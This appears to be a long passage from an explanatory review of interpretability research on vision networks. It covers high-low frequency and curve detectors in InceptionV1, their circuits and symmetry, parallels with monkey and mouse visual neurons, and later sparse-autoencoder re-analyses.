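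Photographs that strongly activate high-low frequency detectors often show a sharp object, such as the lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. The detectors don't require an object boundary, though, and one also responds to the text of a watermark and to the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. When the researchers generated a varied set of feature visualisations for one unit, all of them kept the contrast between high and low frequencies.

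To test the label more directly, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used synthetic images whose two halves differ in spatial frequency, varying the orientation of the whole pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. The tuning curves showed that each unit responds to a limited range of orientations and that the fifteen units together cover the full 360 degrees. They need to cover the full circle because turning the pattern by 180 degrees swaps the high- and low-frequency sides, which requires a different detector.

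The weights suggest that each high-low frequency detector combines texture detectors with no particular orientation from the layer below, placing one kind on each side of the border, rather than lining up smaller detectors for the same transition along it. Most of the conv2d2 units strongly connected to a high-low frequency detector fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. All the high-low frequency detectors use the same two groups and differ only in the spatial arrangement of the weights.

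The researchers then checked the two groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that rewrites a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. For detector *d*, let *W* be the weight from conv2d2 unit *c* at position (*x*, *y*). The approximation is

$$W_d(c,x,y)\;\approx\;H_c\,S^{H}_d(x,y)+L_c\,S^{L}_d(x,y),\qquad H_c,\,L_c\ge 0$$

*H* gives each conv2d2 unit's share in the high-frequency part, and *L* gives its share in the low-frequency part. All the detectors use these same two lists. Each detector also has its own grids *S*, whose numbers can be positive or negative and show where each part excites or inhibits it. After multiplying out the bottleneck, a detector has 192 × 9 = 1,728 weights from conv2d2. The approximation replaces these with two grids of nine numbers plus the two shared lists.

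A simplified version shows why this works. The high-frequency part has weight +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the low-frequency part has weight −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

| Left side | Right side | High-frequency part | Low-frequency part | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse | Fine | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
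| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factorisation alone doesn't prove much, because asking for two factors always produces two. A further test with synthetic images, this time with a single frequency, provides better evidence. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both mostly ignored the pattern's orientation. Bright greens and magentas also activated the high-frequency factor slightly, which may explain why those colours appear in the feature visualisations.

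Another worry is that the bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a already forces the weights into something close to this form. The researchers therefore repeated the factorisation in AlexNet and two other networks, some of which have no such bottleneck, and again found one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor. The account is incomplete even for InceptionV1. For instance, unit 181 of conv2d2 already detects a contrast between textures, but its weights to one detector suggest that it mostly serves as another source of high-frequency input rather than contributing through the first design.

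### How boundary detectors use them

The next layer, mixed3b, combines high-low frequency detectors much as conv2d1 combines Gabor filters. Unit 345 has positive weights, along a vertical line, for detectors with the fine side on either the left or the right, so it responds to a vertical boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side is fine.

If a high-low frequency detector has a negative weight to a later unit at some position and angle, the later unit responds best when there is no boundary there. The later unit's response can therefore depend on where an object continues as well as where it ends. Unit 314, which detects double boundaries, has both positive and negative weights from these detectors.

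The researchers ranked the units of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect some kind of boundary. The researchers suggested that boundary detection is, loosely speaking, the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, since training only produces features that help later ones. By this count it is their most important use, but they also feed units for bumps, divots, curves, textures and an hourglass shape. Measuring how much worse the network would detect boundaries without these detectors would take an ablation, because the weights only show which units receive their signal.

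### The same detectors in other networks

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, the detectors were single units and formed a family that covered all orientations. They appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, measured as the layer's position divided by the number of layers.

The match in depth is only approximate, because AlexNet has so few layers that a shift of one layer changes the relative depth by more than ten percentage points. Most of these networks were also trained on ImageNet, whose photographs often show a sharp subject against a blurred background. An AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, is a better test of whether the training images matter, and in that network the researchers found only candidates for three orientations.

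Stronger support comes from a different laboratory, which found similar units while looking for something else. Earlier recordings had shown that some neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, looked for the same behaviour in AlexNet. They showed the network 2,534 images, made from 51 shapes in up to eight rotations and seven levels of blur, and recorded how its units responded.

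Entezari and Bair's strict test picked out seven of the 256 units in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. One of these responded to a textured region at the upper right and a blurred or blank region at the lower left, and the opposite arrangement suppressed it most. Entezari and Bair called this a blur-contrast boundary unit. They then inspected all 256 units by eye, using the ten patches, out of more than 36 million, that excited each unit most and the ten that suppressed it most. They judged 36 units (14%) to be mainly of this type and another 16 to be partly so.

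The first test missed most of these units because it blurred the whole shape. Blur increases the response from one half of a unit's receptive field and decreases it from the other half, so the effects can cancel. The synthetic images in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* avoid this by using a different frequency on each side.

Both teams found their AlexNet examples in the same layer. The category makes up 14% of that layer in AlexNet and 6% of mixed3a in InceptionV1, but both counts depend on human judgement, and one team may have defined the category more broadly.

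### Similar cells in animals

Entezari and Bair predicted that visual cortex contains such cells too and suggested V4 as a place to look. Earlier researchers had already found neurons in cats that respond to boundaries between textures without a difference in brightness. In macaques, one major study had concluded that V2, the area after V1, probably isn't directly involved in encoding shapes defined by texture.

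The closest match to high-low frequency detectors so far is a group of mouse V1 neurons whose receptive fields have two parts. One part responds to a fixed pattern and the other to any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues point out the parallel. In 76.5% of these neurons, the texture part also responded best to higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part did.

Recordings from the animals support the division into two parts. Images built with this division produced 86% of the response to the varied images that the researchers had generated without assuming it. Images with a single texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31%. Blanking the fixed part of a neuron's best image reduced the response to 74%, and blanking the texture part reduced it to 33%, so both parts contributed.

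To find out what kinds of boundary activate these neurons, the team took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced each bird and its background with stripes, which could differ in frequency, orientation, or both. They ran pieces of these images through their model of 1,200 neurons and noted which piece activated each neuron most. That piece contained a boundary for 99.1% of the neurons. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to a single set of stripes with no boundary.

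These boundary results come from the model, although it predicted the animals' responses to other images well. Frequency also had a weak effect in ordinary photographs. In most neurons, higher frequency in the texture part went with a stronger predicted response, but the median correlation was only 0.09. For the fixed part, it was −0.14.

The mouse neurons are also more selective than the units in InceptionV1. A high-low frequency detector responds to many fine patterns on one side and many coarse ones on the other. When Ding and colleagues gave the mouse neurons a texture that suited other neurons, activity fell to 74%, and when they put random pieces of photographs in the fixed part, it fell to 55%. So the mouse cells are probably related to high-low frequency detectors, sharing their sensitivity to a change in frequency but also requiring particular patterns. It is still unclear whether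 monkeys have them, because V1 is organised differently in mice and primates.

### Whether the families are natural kinds

Olah's team compared its sorting to the work of Dmitri Mendeleev, who is said to have found the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them. Some historians doubt the story about the cards, but the team's point was that sorting can be useful before anyone has a theory to justify it. The team asked in the catalogue, as Olah did in his talk, whether there might be a "periodic table" of visual features. The team also wrote that the catalogue's families might be helpful to people but somewhat arbitrary.

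Mendeleev's table became convincing because it had a rule for ordering the elements, and he could use the rule to predict elements that nobody had found yet. Some families of units have a similar rule. Rotating an image that activates one high-low frequency detector should activate another member of the family. Membership then depends on a measurement, and a gap in the orientations would predict a detector that someone could look for. A family such as "textures" has no comparable rule. A few families are therefore something like columns of a periodic table, but no known rule orders the families themselves.

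There is evidence that training groups some units as the team did, although the training error doesn't specify which features belong in which of an Inception module's parallel branches. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that all nine black-and-white detectors in mixed3a are in the branch with filters five positions wide, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the detectors were placed among the units at random, the probability that all nine would be in that branch would be about (32/256)⁹, or one in 134 million. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related units are in the corresponding branch, which has 96 of 480 units, and the probability of that happening by chance is below one in 10²⁰.

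Filter size might explain part of this, because wide filters could suit some features better, but it doesn't explain why the wide branch specialises in colour in one layer and in curves in the neighbouring layer, which has the same choice of filter sizes. A more serious limit is that sharing a branch is good evidence that units belong together but doesn't show where one family ends and another begins. Along with its curve detectors, the wide branch of mixed3b has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use the same parts as curves.

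Voss and colleagues also tried a method that needs no human labels. They took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of a version of InceptionV1 and computed the main patterns of connection between units. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next appeared to follow spatial frequency. The colour pattern was also strongest when the network was trained on Places instead of ImageNet, which suggests that this split is part of the network's own structure. However, the method covers only the earliest layers, where the families were least in doubt.

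The case for natural kinds is weakest for the units that fitted no family. Many units in mixed3b have no simple description in terms of shapes and colours, but aren't yet specific to any object. Some seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. The team could only group them loosely or leave them unclassified. In the talk, Olah also raised the possibility that some features are hidden because each is a small part of many units.

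Later work suggests that some units the catalogue left unclassified are mixtures of familiar features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of these layers into cleaner features. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which the catalogue had left unclassified, split into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabors, all familiar types. Some units with a good label were also mixtures. Unit 376 of mixed3b, one of the object boundary detectors that use high-low frequency input, split into a general boundary detector and one for boundaries with fur on one side. Gorton presented these as early examples and did not measure how common they are. If they are typical, some of the catalogue's families are real but the units are imperfect members of them, and a unit that fits no family may belong to several.

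## Curve detectors and how they are built

Ten units in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in its own range of orientations. Researchers have tested them more closely than any other units in InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues at OpenAI chose these units as a test case in the dispute over whether units have meanings. Most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, many doubt that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and curve detectors fall in between. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the input that the team could trace their connections back to the image. The work took months, though the team had expected it to take a week.

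A circle with a radius of 60 pixels is 120 pixels across, wider than the 91-pixel receptive field of mixed3b. A unit in that layer can therefore respond to an arc of at most about 100 degrees of such a circle.

### Four claims and seven arguments

Cammarata's team made three claims about each unit: the curve itself activates it (causality), it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures (generality), and it has no important second meaning (purity). They also claimed that the ten units together cover all orientations (family).

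In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units detect curves. None is specific to curves, so researchers can apply the same arguments to other units.

| Argument | What the researchers do | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Build an image that activates the unit strongly | Causality |
| Dataset examples | Inspect photographs across the range of activation | Purity |
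| Synthetic examples | Draw curves with chosen properties | Generality |
| Joint tuning | Rotate photographs and record the whole family | Family |
| Feature implementation | Read the weights from earlier units | Causality and purity |
| Feature use | Read the weights to later units | Purity, indirectly |
| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand to copy the unit | The account of the mechanism |

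Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the team rewarded the images for differing from each other. This makes it unlikely that a unit responds about equally to curves and to something unrelated, but it reveals little about weak activations.

Olah and colleagues accept that the seven arguments do not rule out a rare second kind of stimulus that also activates the units. The arguments concern what the units detect and how, so none of them measures how much worse the network would classify photographs without its curve detectors.

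### Unit 3b:379 in photographs

The team ran its most laborious tests on a single unit, 3b:379. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Its positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, so each equal step up in activation is rarer by the same factor, and most firings are weak. This is roughly what one would expect from a curve detector, because clear curves of the right size and orientation are rare in photographs.

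The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the feature visualisation. Curves that were too flat, slightly off in orientation or interrupted produced weak positive activations. Most images with activations near zero showed straight lines or no arc, and some showed curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from it.

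Many of the photographs with the strongest activations show clocks, so perhaps the unit detects clocks. To check, the team calculated how much each mixed3a unit contributed to the activation. For mixed3a channel *c* at offset (*i*, *j*), the contribution is

$$A_c(i,j)=W_c(i,j)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

where *W* is the weight to 3b:379 and *h* is the activation in mixed3a. The team then used feature visualisation to build an image from the absolute values of these contributions, which shows both what excited the unit and what inhibited it. The images showed curves. The calculation is slightly approximate, because the weights skip over a bottleneck that contains a ReLU of its own.

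Cammarata also labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The team had drawn the images at random, taking the same number from each activation range of width 100. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and "opposing" curves, which were more than 45 degrees off. The labels matched the activations well. Cammarata noticed no curve in some images that activated the unit, but the contribution images often showed a faint one. The team suggested that 3b:379 was better than a human at finding subtle curves.

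That suggestion needs more support. Only one person did the labelling, and after hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge. The contribution images are also weak evidence, because they are built from mixed3a units that mostly detect lines and curves. They would probably contain curve-like shapes whatever had activated the unit.

Sampling equally from each band also makes strong activations look much more common than they are. When the team weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs, strong activations were too rare to see on the plot. In the weighted data, most images labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all.

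Labelling errors could produce much of this effect. Say 100 of 100,000 image patches contain a clear curve, and the unit fires strongly for all 100. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the other 99,900 patches as curves, that adds 999 false curves, and the unit will seem to have found only 9% of the patches labelled as curves. For this reason the team didn't publish a precision-recall curve, the usual way to report how many detections are correct and how many targets a detector misses.

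Instead, the team measured each kind of image's contribution to the unit's expected activation:

$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\int a\,p(a)\,da$$

Here *p*(*a*) is how often activation *a* occurs. This measure counts each firing in proportion to its strength. That makes sense because the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, so an activation of 500 has five times the effect of one of 100. If the positive activations were exactly exponential, the strongest tenth of firings would supply 33% of the total activation and the weaker half 15%.

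By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. That may be right, but 55% is a small majority for the best-studied unit in the network, and the photographs alone can't rule out that it also responds weakly to a scattering of other things. The argument that it responds only to curves therefore depends heavily on the weights.

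### Drawn curves and angles

Photographs contain few clear curves, and none are labelled with a radius, so the team drew its own curves. It varied their orientation and curvature and plotted each unit's activation as a heatmap. Some of these simple drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The drawings that activated a unit most had about the same orientation and curvature as its feature visualisation.

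The strong activations on the heatmap form a triangle because tighter curves activate the unit over a wider range of orientations. An arc 60 pixels long turns through 11 degrees if its radius is 300 pixels, 57 degrees if the radius is 60, and 172 degrees if the radius is 20. A tightly curved arc therefore contains pieces in many orientations, and one of these orientations is likely to match the one the unit detects. A straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, activates the unit only partially and only in a narrow band of orientations.

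Changing the colour of the drawings or filling in the shape made little difference to the response. This supports the idea that the detectors respond to curves in general, and it shows that a change of colour or brightness at an edge can't fully explain the response.

A corner activates the units to some extent, but a smooth arc activates them more. To test whether the units respond to any shape that has an edge in the right place, the team drew angles in place of curves. The heatmap showed two thin lines, one for each arm of the angle, where that arm lined up with the unit's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the two lines met, which is where the angle most resembled the curve. When the team rounded off the corner in steps, the maximum activation rose with each step.

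The heatmaps also had fine wisps, where barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Orientation and curvature are only two of the ways an image can change, so the team expected a search over all possible pixel changes to find worse failures. The same fragility appears as early as the Gabor units of conv2d1. The generality claim is therefore true of curves on the whole, but a particular curve can still fail to activate the unit as expected.

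Another oddity is "combing", in which small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, slightly increase the activation. The team saw this in curve detectors from many networks, including ones trained on scenes instead of ImageNet, and in line detectors. Something similar may occur in monkeys. When researchers evolved images to excite one neuron in a monkey's visual area V4, one of the most effective was a round shape with lines sticking out.

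Nobody knows why combing happens. The lines may appear because curves in photographs often have lines next to them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock's rim. They might also help the network detect fur, or add contrast between the curve and its surroundings.

The team suggests that combing is a side effect of how the network avoids responding to textures. A curve detector should respond less when many parallel lines run beside the curve, because the image is then probably a repeating pattern. One way to achieve this is to give the unit positive weights from detectors of perpendicular edges, which parallel lines inhibit. Parallel lines then reduce the unit's input, but never by more than those detectors were supplying. If this is right, perpendicular lines activate the unit only because these weights are a convenient way to penalise parallel ones.

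### Covering every orientation

To test whether the curve detectors form a family, the team took photographs that activated one detector, rotated them, and recorded the activations of all the units. Each unit's tuning curve was bell-shaped and centered on its preferred orientation. As one unit's activation fell, the next unit's rose. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same feature, since only the angle of each photograph changed.

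Ten evenly spaced units would be 36 degrees apart. The actual spacing is uneven and leaves gaps. "Double curve" units, which respond at two orientations, partly fill these gaps, as do additional curve features that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders.

Cammarata showed a whole family of curve detectors at once by plotting their activations around a circle, where the angle on the plot represents the curve's orientation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the same kind of radial tuning curve to identify curve detectors in transformers. The method fills every patch of an image with a curve and records the feature's maximum activation at each angle.

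Neuroscientists would call orientation a tuning dimension of these units, a stimulus property that explains much of the variation in a group's activations. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) point out that Cammarata's team found this dimension by hand. Dey's team developed an automatic method that recovered the expected dimensions in conv2d0 and conv2d1, but they didn't test it on the layers that contain curve detectors. Fel and colleagues treat the separate curve units as fragments of one continuous feature that covers every orientation.

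### How the network builds a curve

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over five layers. The Gabor filters of conv2d0 feed the complex Gabor units of conv2d1, which feed the line detectors and tiny curve detectors of conv2d2. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues note in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) that the separate Gabor segments are still visible in the feature visualisations of the tiny curve detectors.

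Two kinds of conv2d2 unit matter most here. "Concentric curve" units respond best to several nested curves of increasing radius, which may be how the later detectors can respond to curves of such a wide range of sizes. "Combed edge" units respond to a line with smaller lines sticking out of it and contribute to the combing in later layers.

Mixed3a has the first curve detectors that don't need nested curves. Each unit also responds weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from its preferred orientation, a flaw the team calls an echo. The curve detectors in mixed3b, which mainly combine these early curve detectors with line detectors, have no echoes.

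A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a late one, with neighbouring positions 8 pixels apart in the image. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve they detect, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. The late detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same arc are negative.

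The negative weights help the circuit distinguish an arch from a bowl. The line is horizontal at the top of an arch and at the bottom of a bowl, so a detector for short horizontal lines responds to both. The two differ only in the direction they bend. In a simplified version of the circuit, a late unit for arches has weights of +1 from early arch detectors at five positions and −1 from early bowl detectors at the same positions. Each early detector outputs 1 for its own shape and 0.3 for the opposite one.

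| Image | Each early arch unit | Each early bowl unit | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full arch | 1 | 0.3 | 5 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Full bowl | 0.3 | 1 | 5 × (0.3 − 1) = −3.5 | 0 |
| Arch at one position only | 1 at one position | 0.3 at one position | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The echo is gone, and a fragment of a curve produces a weak response. This matches the weak activations the team saw for incomplete curves in photographs. The real circuit is less regular. For example, when the early and late units differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two agree better. The line detectors also supply positive input, which probably helps explain why a straight edge still activates the late units a little.

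Descriptions of such circuits usually concentrate on the positive weights, which combine lines into curves and curves into circles. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that this kind of account is fundamentally incomplete, because about half of the weights in a typical network are negative. Inhibition also differs from excitation because the ReLU discards everything below zero. They support their argument with experiments that removed inhibitory connections. The curve circuit fits their view, because removing the negative weights from the simplified version above would bring back the echo.

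### Weights that rotate

The weights of the ten curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of each other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this as equivariance: transforming the image has the same effect as rearranging the units. In symbols,

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

where *x* is an image, *f*(*x*) is the list of ten activations at one position, and *g* is a rotation. With ten evenly spaced units, turning the image by 36 degrees would move every activation one place along the list.

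For this to work, the weights must have the same symmetry. If *T* rotates a unit into the corresponding member of its family, then the weight from unit *a* to unit *b* must satisfy

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

with the grid of weights itself rotated too. Only the angle between the two units matters. Take four early and four late curve detectors, each set spaced 90 degrees apart. There are 16 grids of weights between them, but with perfect symmetry only four would be different, for relative angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Anyone who understood those four would understand the rest. Across the whole curve circuit, the symmetry reduces what there is to understand by a factor of about 50.

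An ordinary convolutional network forces this kind of equality only for shifts, because it applies each filter with the same weights everywhere in the image. Nothing in InceptionV1's design makes it learn rotated copies of a filter, so training must have produced them.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network whose design did force rotation. Half of its units came in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond identically at every angle. Without tuning, its accuracy was very poor, but it learned curve detectors, along with boundary, divot and fur detectors like those in mixed3b. They count this as a successful prediction. It is, but a narrow one, because the network only had to learn a curve detector and the design guaranteed the 15 other rotated copies.

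The symmetry in InceptionV1 is only approximate. Some families have missing members, and a unit may be wired slightly differently from the rest of its family. Olah and colleagues chose the four curve detectors in their example for their clean weights and even spacing, so the other six are probably messier.

### A hand-set copy

If the team understood the circuit, it should have been able to build one. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small artificial network whose weights the team set by hand, without training. Olah said in his 2020 talk that it re-created hundreds of units over five layers, and that a short Python program filled in the weights. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, too many to choose one by one, but the rules for setting them are short: place positive weights along the shape, add inhibition, rotate, and repeat for the next layer.

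The team compared the artificial curve units with the natural ones on drawn curves, and the two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units are less robust to colour and texture than the natural ones. In the real network, shape units receive increasing input from texture and colour units with each layer, and the simple rules used to build the artificial units leave most of that input out.

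The copy shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, though InceptionV1 may also use its weights for something else. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second algorithm when they read the curve detectors' weights, but they found many small weights whose role they couldn't explain.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, raised the same problem as a general objection to circuit diagrams, asking what justifies ignoring all the other connections. To address it, they calculated how much each grid of weights influenced a chosen unit, automatically deleted the least influential grids, and compared the unit's activations before and after on 2,000 photographs.

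The results are mixed for reading circuits by eye. Some units kept nearly the same activations with very few connections. One AlexNet unit had 12,864 grids of weights leading to it, and keeping just 13 of them gave activations closely correlated with the originals. The activations of other units deteriorated quickly as connections were removed. Choosing connections by their influence on the unit worked better than choosing them by the size of their weights, which is what people usually go by when they draw a circuit. Hamblin and colleagues didn't single out the curve detectors of InceptionV1, whose circuit could be tested in the same way.

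### From curves to circles and cups

Later units take the curve detectors as inputs. A circle detector, for example, has positive weights from each curve detector at the place where that curve would lie on the circle. An evolute detector, which responds to curves facing away from the centre, arranges the same inputs differently. The network repeats these patterns at several sizes. Tiny curve detectors in conv2d2 feed small circle detectors in mixed3a, and the full curve detectors in mixed3b feed large circle detectors in mixed4a.

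Hamblin and colleagues found independent evidence for this kind of construction in AlexNet. One unit in its fourth convolutional layer responds to concentric circles. They drew 90-degree arcs of many sizes and rotations, chose two that activated the unit strongly, and extracted the connections responsible for its response to each. The two sets of connections shared less than a tenth of their grids, so the unit detects arcs at different rotations through largely separate circuits. Each circuit still responded to arcs of many sizes. Right-angled corners pushed the unit's value below zero, which helps keep it from responding to squares.

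The label "curve detector" fits less well in mixed4a. Unit 4a:406 looks at first like a curve detector for one orientation, with unexplained responses at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata's team concluded that it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. They admit that this is a judgement call, since mixed4a is where the network moves from abstract shapes to objects.

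### Curvature in monkeys and in AlexNet

The method of the drawn-curve experiments comes from neuroscience. In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) showed macaques 362 images of simple shapes in various rotations and found that many neurons respond to a particular piece of an outline at a particular place on the shape, such as a concavity on the right.

They described such neurons with a model that has two bell curves, one for curvature and one for position around the shape's centre. For a piece of outline with curvature *c* at angle *α*, the response is proportional to

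$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\exp\Big(-\frac{(\alpha-\mu_\alpha)^2}{2\sigma_\alpha^2}\Big)$$

where *μ* marks the preferred value and *σ* the width of the tuning. A neuron with a high *μ*_c and *μ*_α = 180° responds to a sharp point on the left.

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the same 362 images to AlexNet and fitted the same model to its units. Many units fitted about as well as V4 neurons. The best fits in both the network and the monkeys had correlations of almost 0.8 between prediction and response. In an untrained network, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, so the architecture alone doesn't produce this tuning. After correction for noise in the recordings, however, the typical V4 neuron fitted the model better than the typical unit in any layer of AlexNet.

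Tests with drawn shapes alone can be misleading. Unit 113 of AlexNet's second convolutional layer fitted the model with a correlation of 0.78 and seemed to detect sharp points at the upper left. But when Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response stayed at 87% of its maximum, while the ranking of shapes by response became almost unrelated to the earlier one. In photographs the unit responded best to lines at one angle, and it had responded to the pointed shapes because they contained long lines at that angle. Unit 3b:379 might have been a similar case, which is why the evidence from photographs and weights matters as much as the evidence from drawings.

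V4 neurons keep their preferences much better than units in AlexNet's earlier layers when a shape moves. One neuron's responses had a correlation of 0.97 before and after the shapes shifted by a sixth of its receptive field. Only AlexNet's last four layers were typically as stable as V4. In the middle layers, the most V4-like units often seemed to respond to parts of object boundaries. One responded to the lower edges of light objects, particularly dog paws, and another to wolf ears and steeples.

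The most V4-like unit by the combined measure was in the deepest layers, but it responded best to photographs of starfish and upright rabbit-like ears. Photographs activated the V4-like units about twice as strongly as the best simple shape did in the second to fourth layers, and four to five times as strongly in the two layers before the output. Curvature is probably just one of several properties that activate these deep units.

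The curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer resemble V4 neurons in responding to a curve at a particular orientation, but in the V4 model the response also depends on where the curve lies on an object. The tests on mixed3b varied the curve itself and didn't establish whether the detectors' responses also depend on its position on an object.

Imaging of V4 supports a more specific parallel with the mixed3b units. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports separate clusters of neurons for curves and for corners in awake macaques, with smoothness as the main difference between the two preferences. The mixed3b units also responded differently when an angle was rounded off. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2020) also reports patches of neurons that responded more to curved than to straight-sided outlines, with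 smaller patches inside them for circles and for curves in particular orientations. But neighbouring neurons differed widely in which shapes they responded to, so the monkey's curve cells look less like rotated copies of one design than the model's ten units do.

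## Curve detectors re-examined with sparse dictionaries

The gaps between the ten curve detectors in mixed3b and the odd "double curve" units would both make sense if InceptionV1 stored curves in combinations of units, which can't be seen by inspecting units one at a time. Since 2024, researchers have re-examined the network with methods that learn a dictionary of such combinations from its activations.

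### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) copies a layer's activations by way of a longer, mostly empty list of numbers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write it in two steps:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

Here *x* holds one layer's activations at one position of the image. The first step turns it into a list *f* of feature activations. The second step rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

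$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$$

The SAE has the same objective as sparse coding, but it computes its code in a single step instead of searching for the best one.

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the SAE's copy of *x* less accurate. Suppose *x* contains a single feature of strength 1, whose direction has length one. The best activation minimises (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which gives *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1, and any feature weaker than 0.1 gets an activation of zero. The Top-K version drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions.

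The penalty also influences which directions the SAE learns. An activation of length 1 that lies halfway between two perpendicular dictionary directions can be described with 0.71 of each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If the activation had its own dictionary direction, the penalty would be only λ. An SAE with spare features therefore tends to give each common pattern its own direction.

### New curve features

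Gorton trained SAEs on the five early layers of InceptionV1. For mixed3b, Gorton used only activations from the branch with 5×5 filters, where the curve detectors are, and gave the SAE eight times as many features as the branch has units. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favouring strong activations because most positions show background and barely activate the layer. Training used 5 billion activations.

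Gorton then tested the features on drawn curves, as Cammarata's team had tested the units. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several gaps in the family by responding to curves at orientations that no unit covered.

The double-curve unit 359 split mainly into three features. Two each responded to a single curve, and the third was another double-curve feature. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher values of λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the two single-curve features grew.

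We would expect this if two separate curve features share the unit, because a stronger penalty favors giving each its own direction. However, researchers choose the penalty, and raising it encourages separate directions in general. The result is therefore good evidence that the unit's activity can be split cleanly, but weaker evidence that the network itself treats the two curves as separate.

Gorton first assumed that each feature would sit in the branch whose filter size suited it best, which made it reasonable to train an SAE on a single branch. Gorton later corrected this assumption, because SAEs trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and some features had almost none there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the new curve detectors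 remain valid, but an SAE trained on one branch misses features that depend on several.

A follow-up, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), trained a dictionary to predict, from the activations for one image, the activations for 16 rotations of it and 16 rotated mirror images. Each feature has 32 sets of directions, one for each version of the image, and comparing them reveals the feature's symmetry. The curve features matched themselves only after a 360-degree rotation, while a line feature matched itself after 180 degrees. Grouping features that were rotated or mirrored copies of each other recovered many of the catalogue's families and separated them more clearly than an ordinary SAE did.

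### Features that form a continuous shape

It isn't obvious where the gap-filling should stop. Orientation is continuous, so a larger dictionary could contain a curve feature for every 10 degrees, or every degree.

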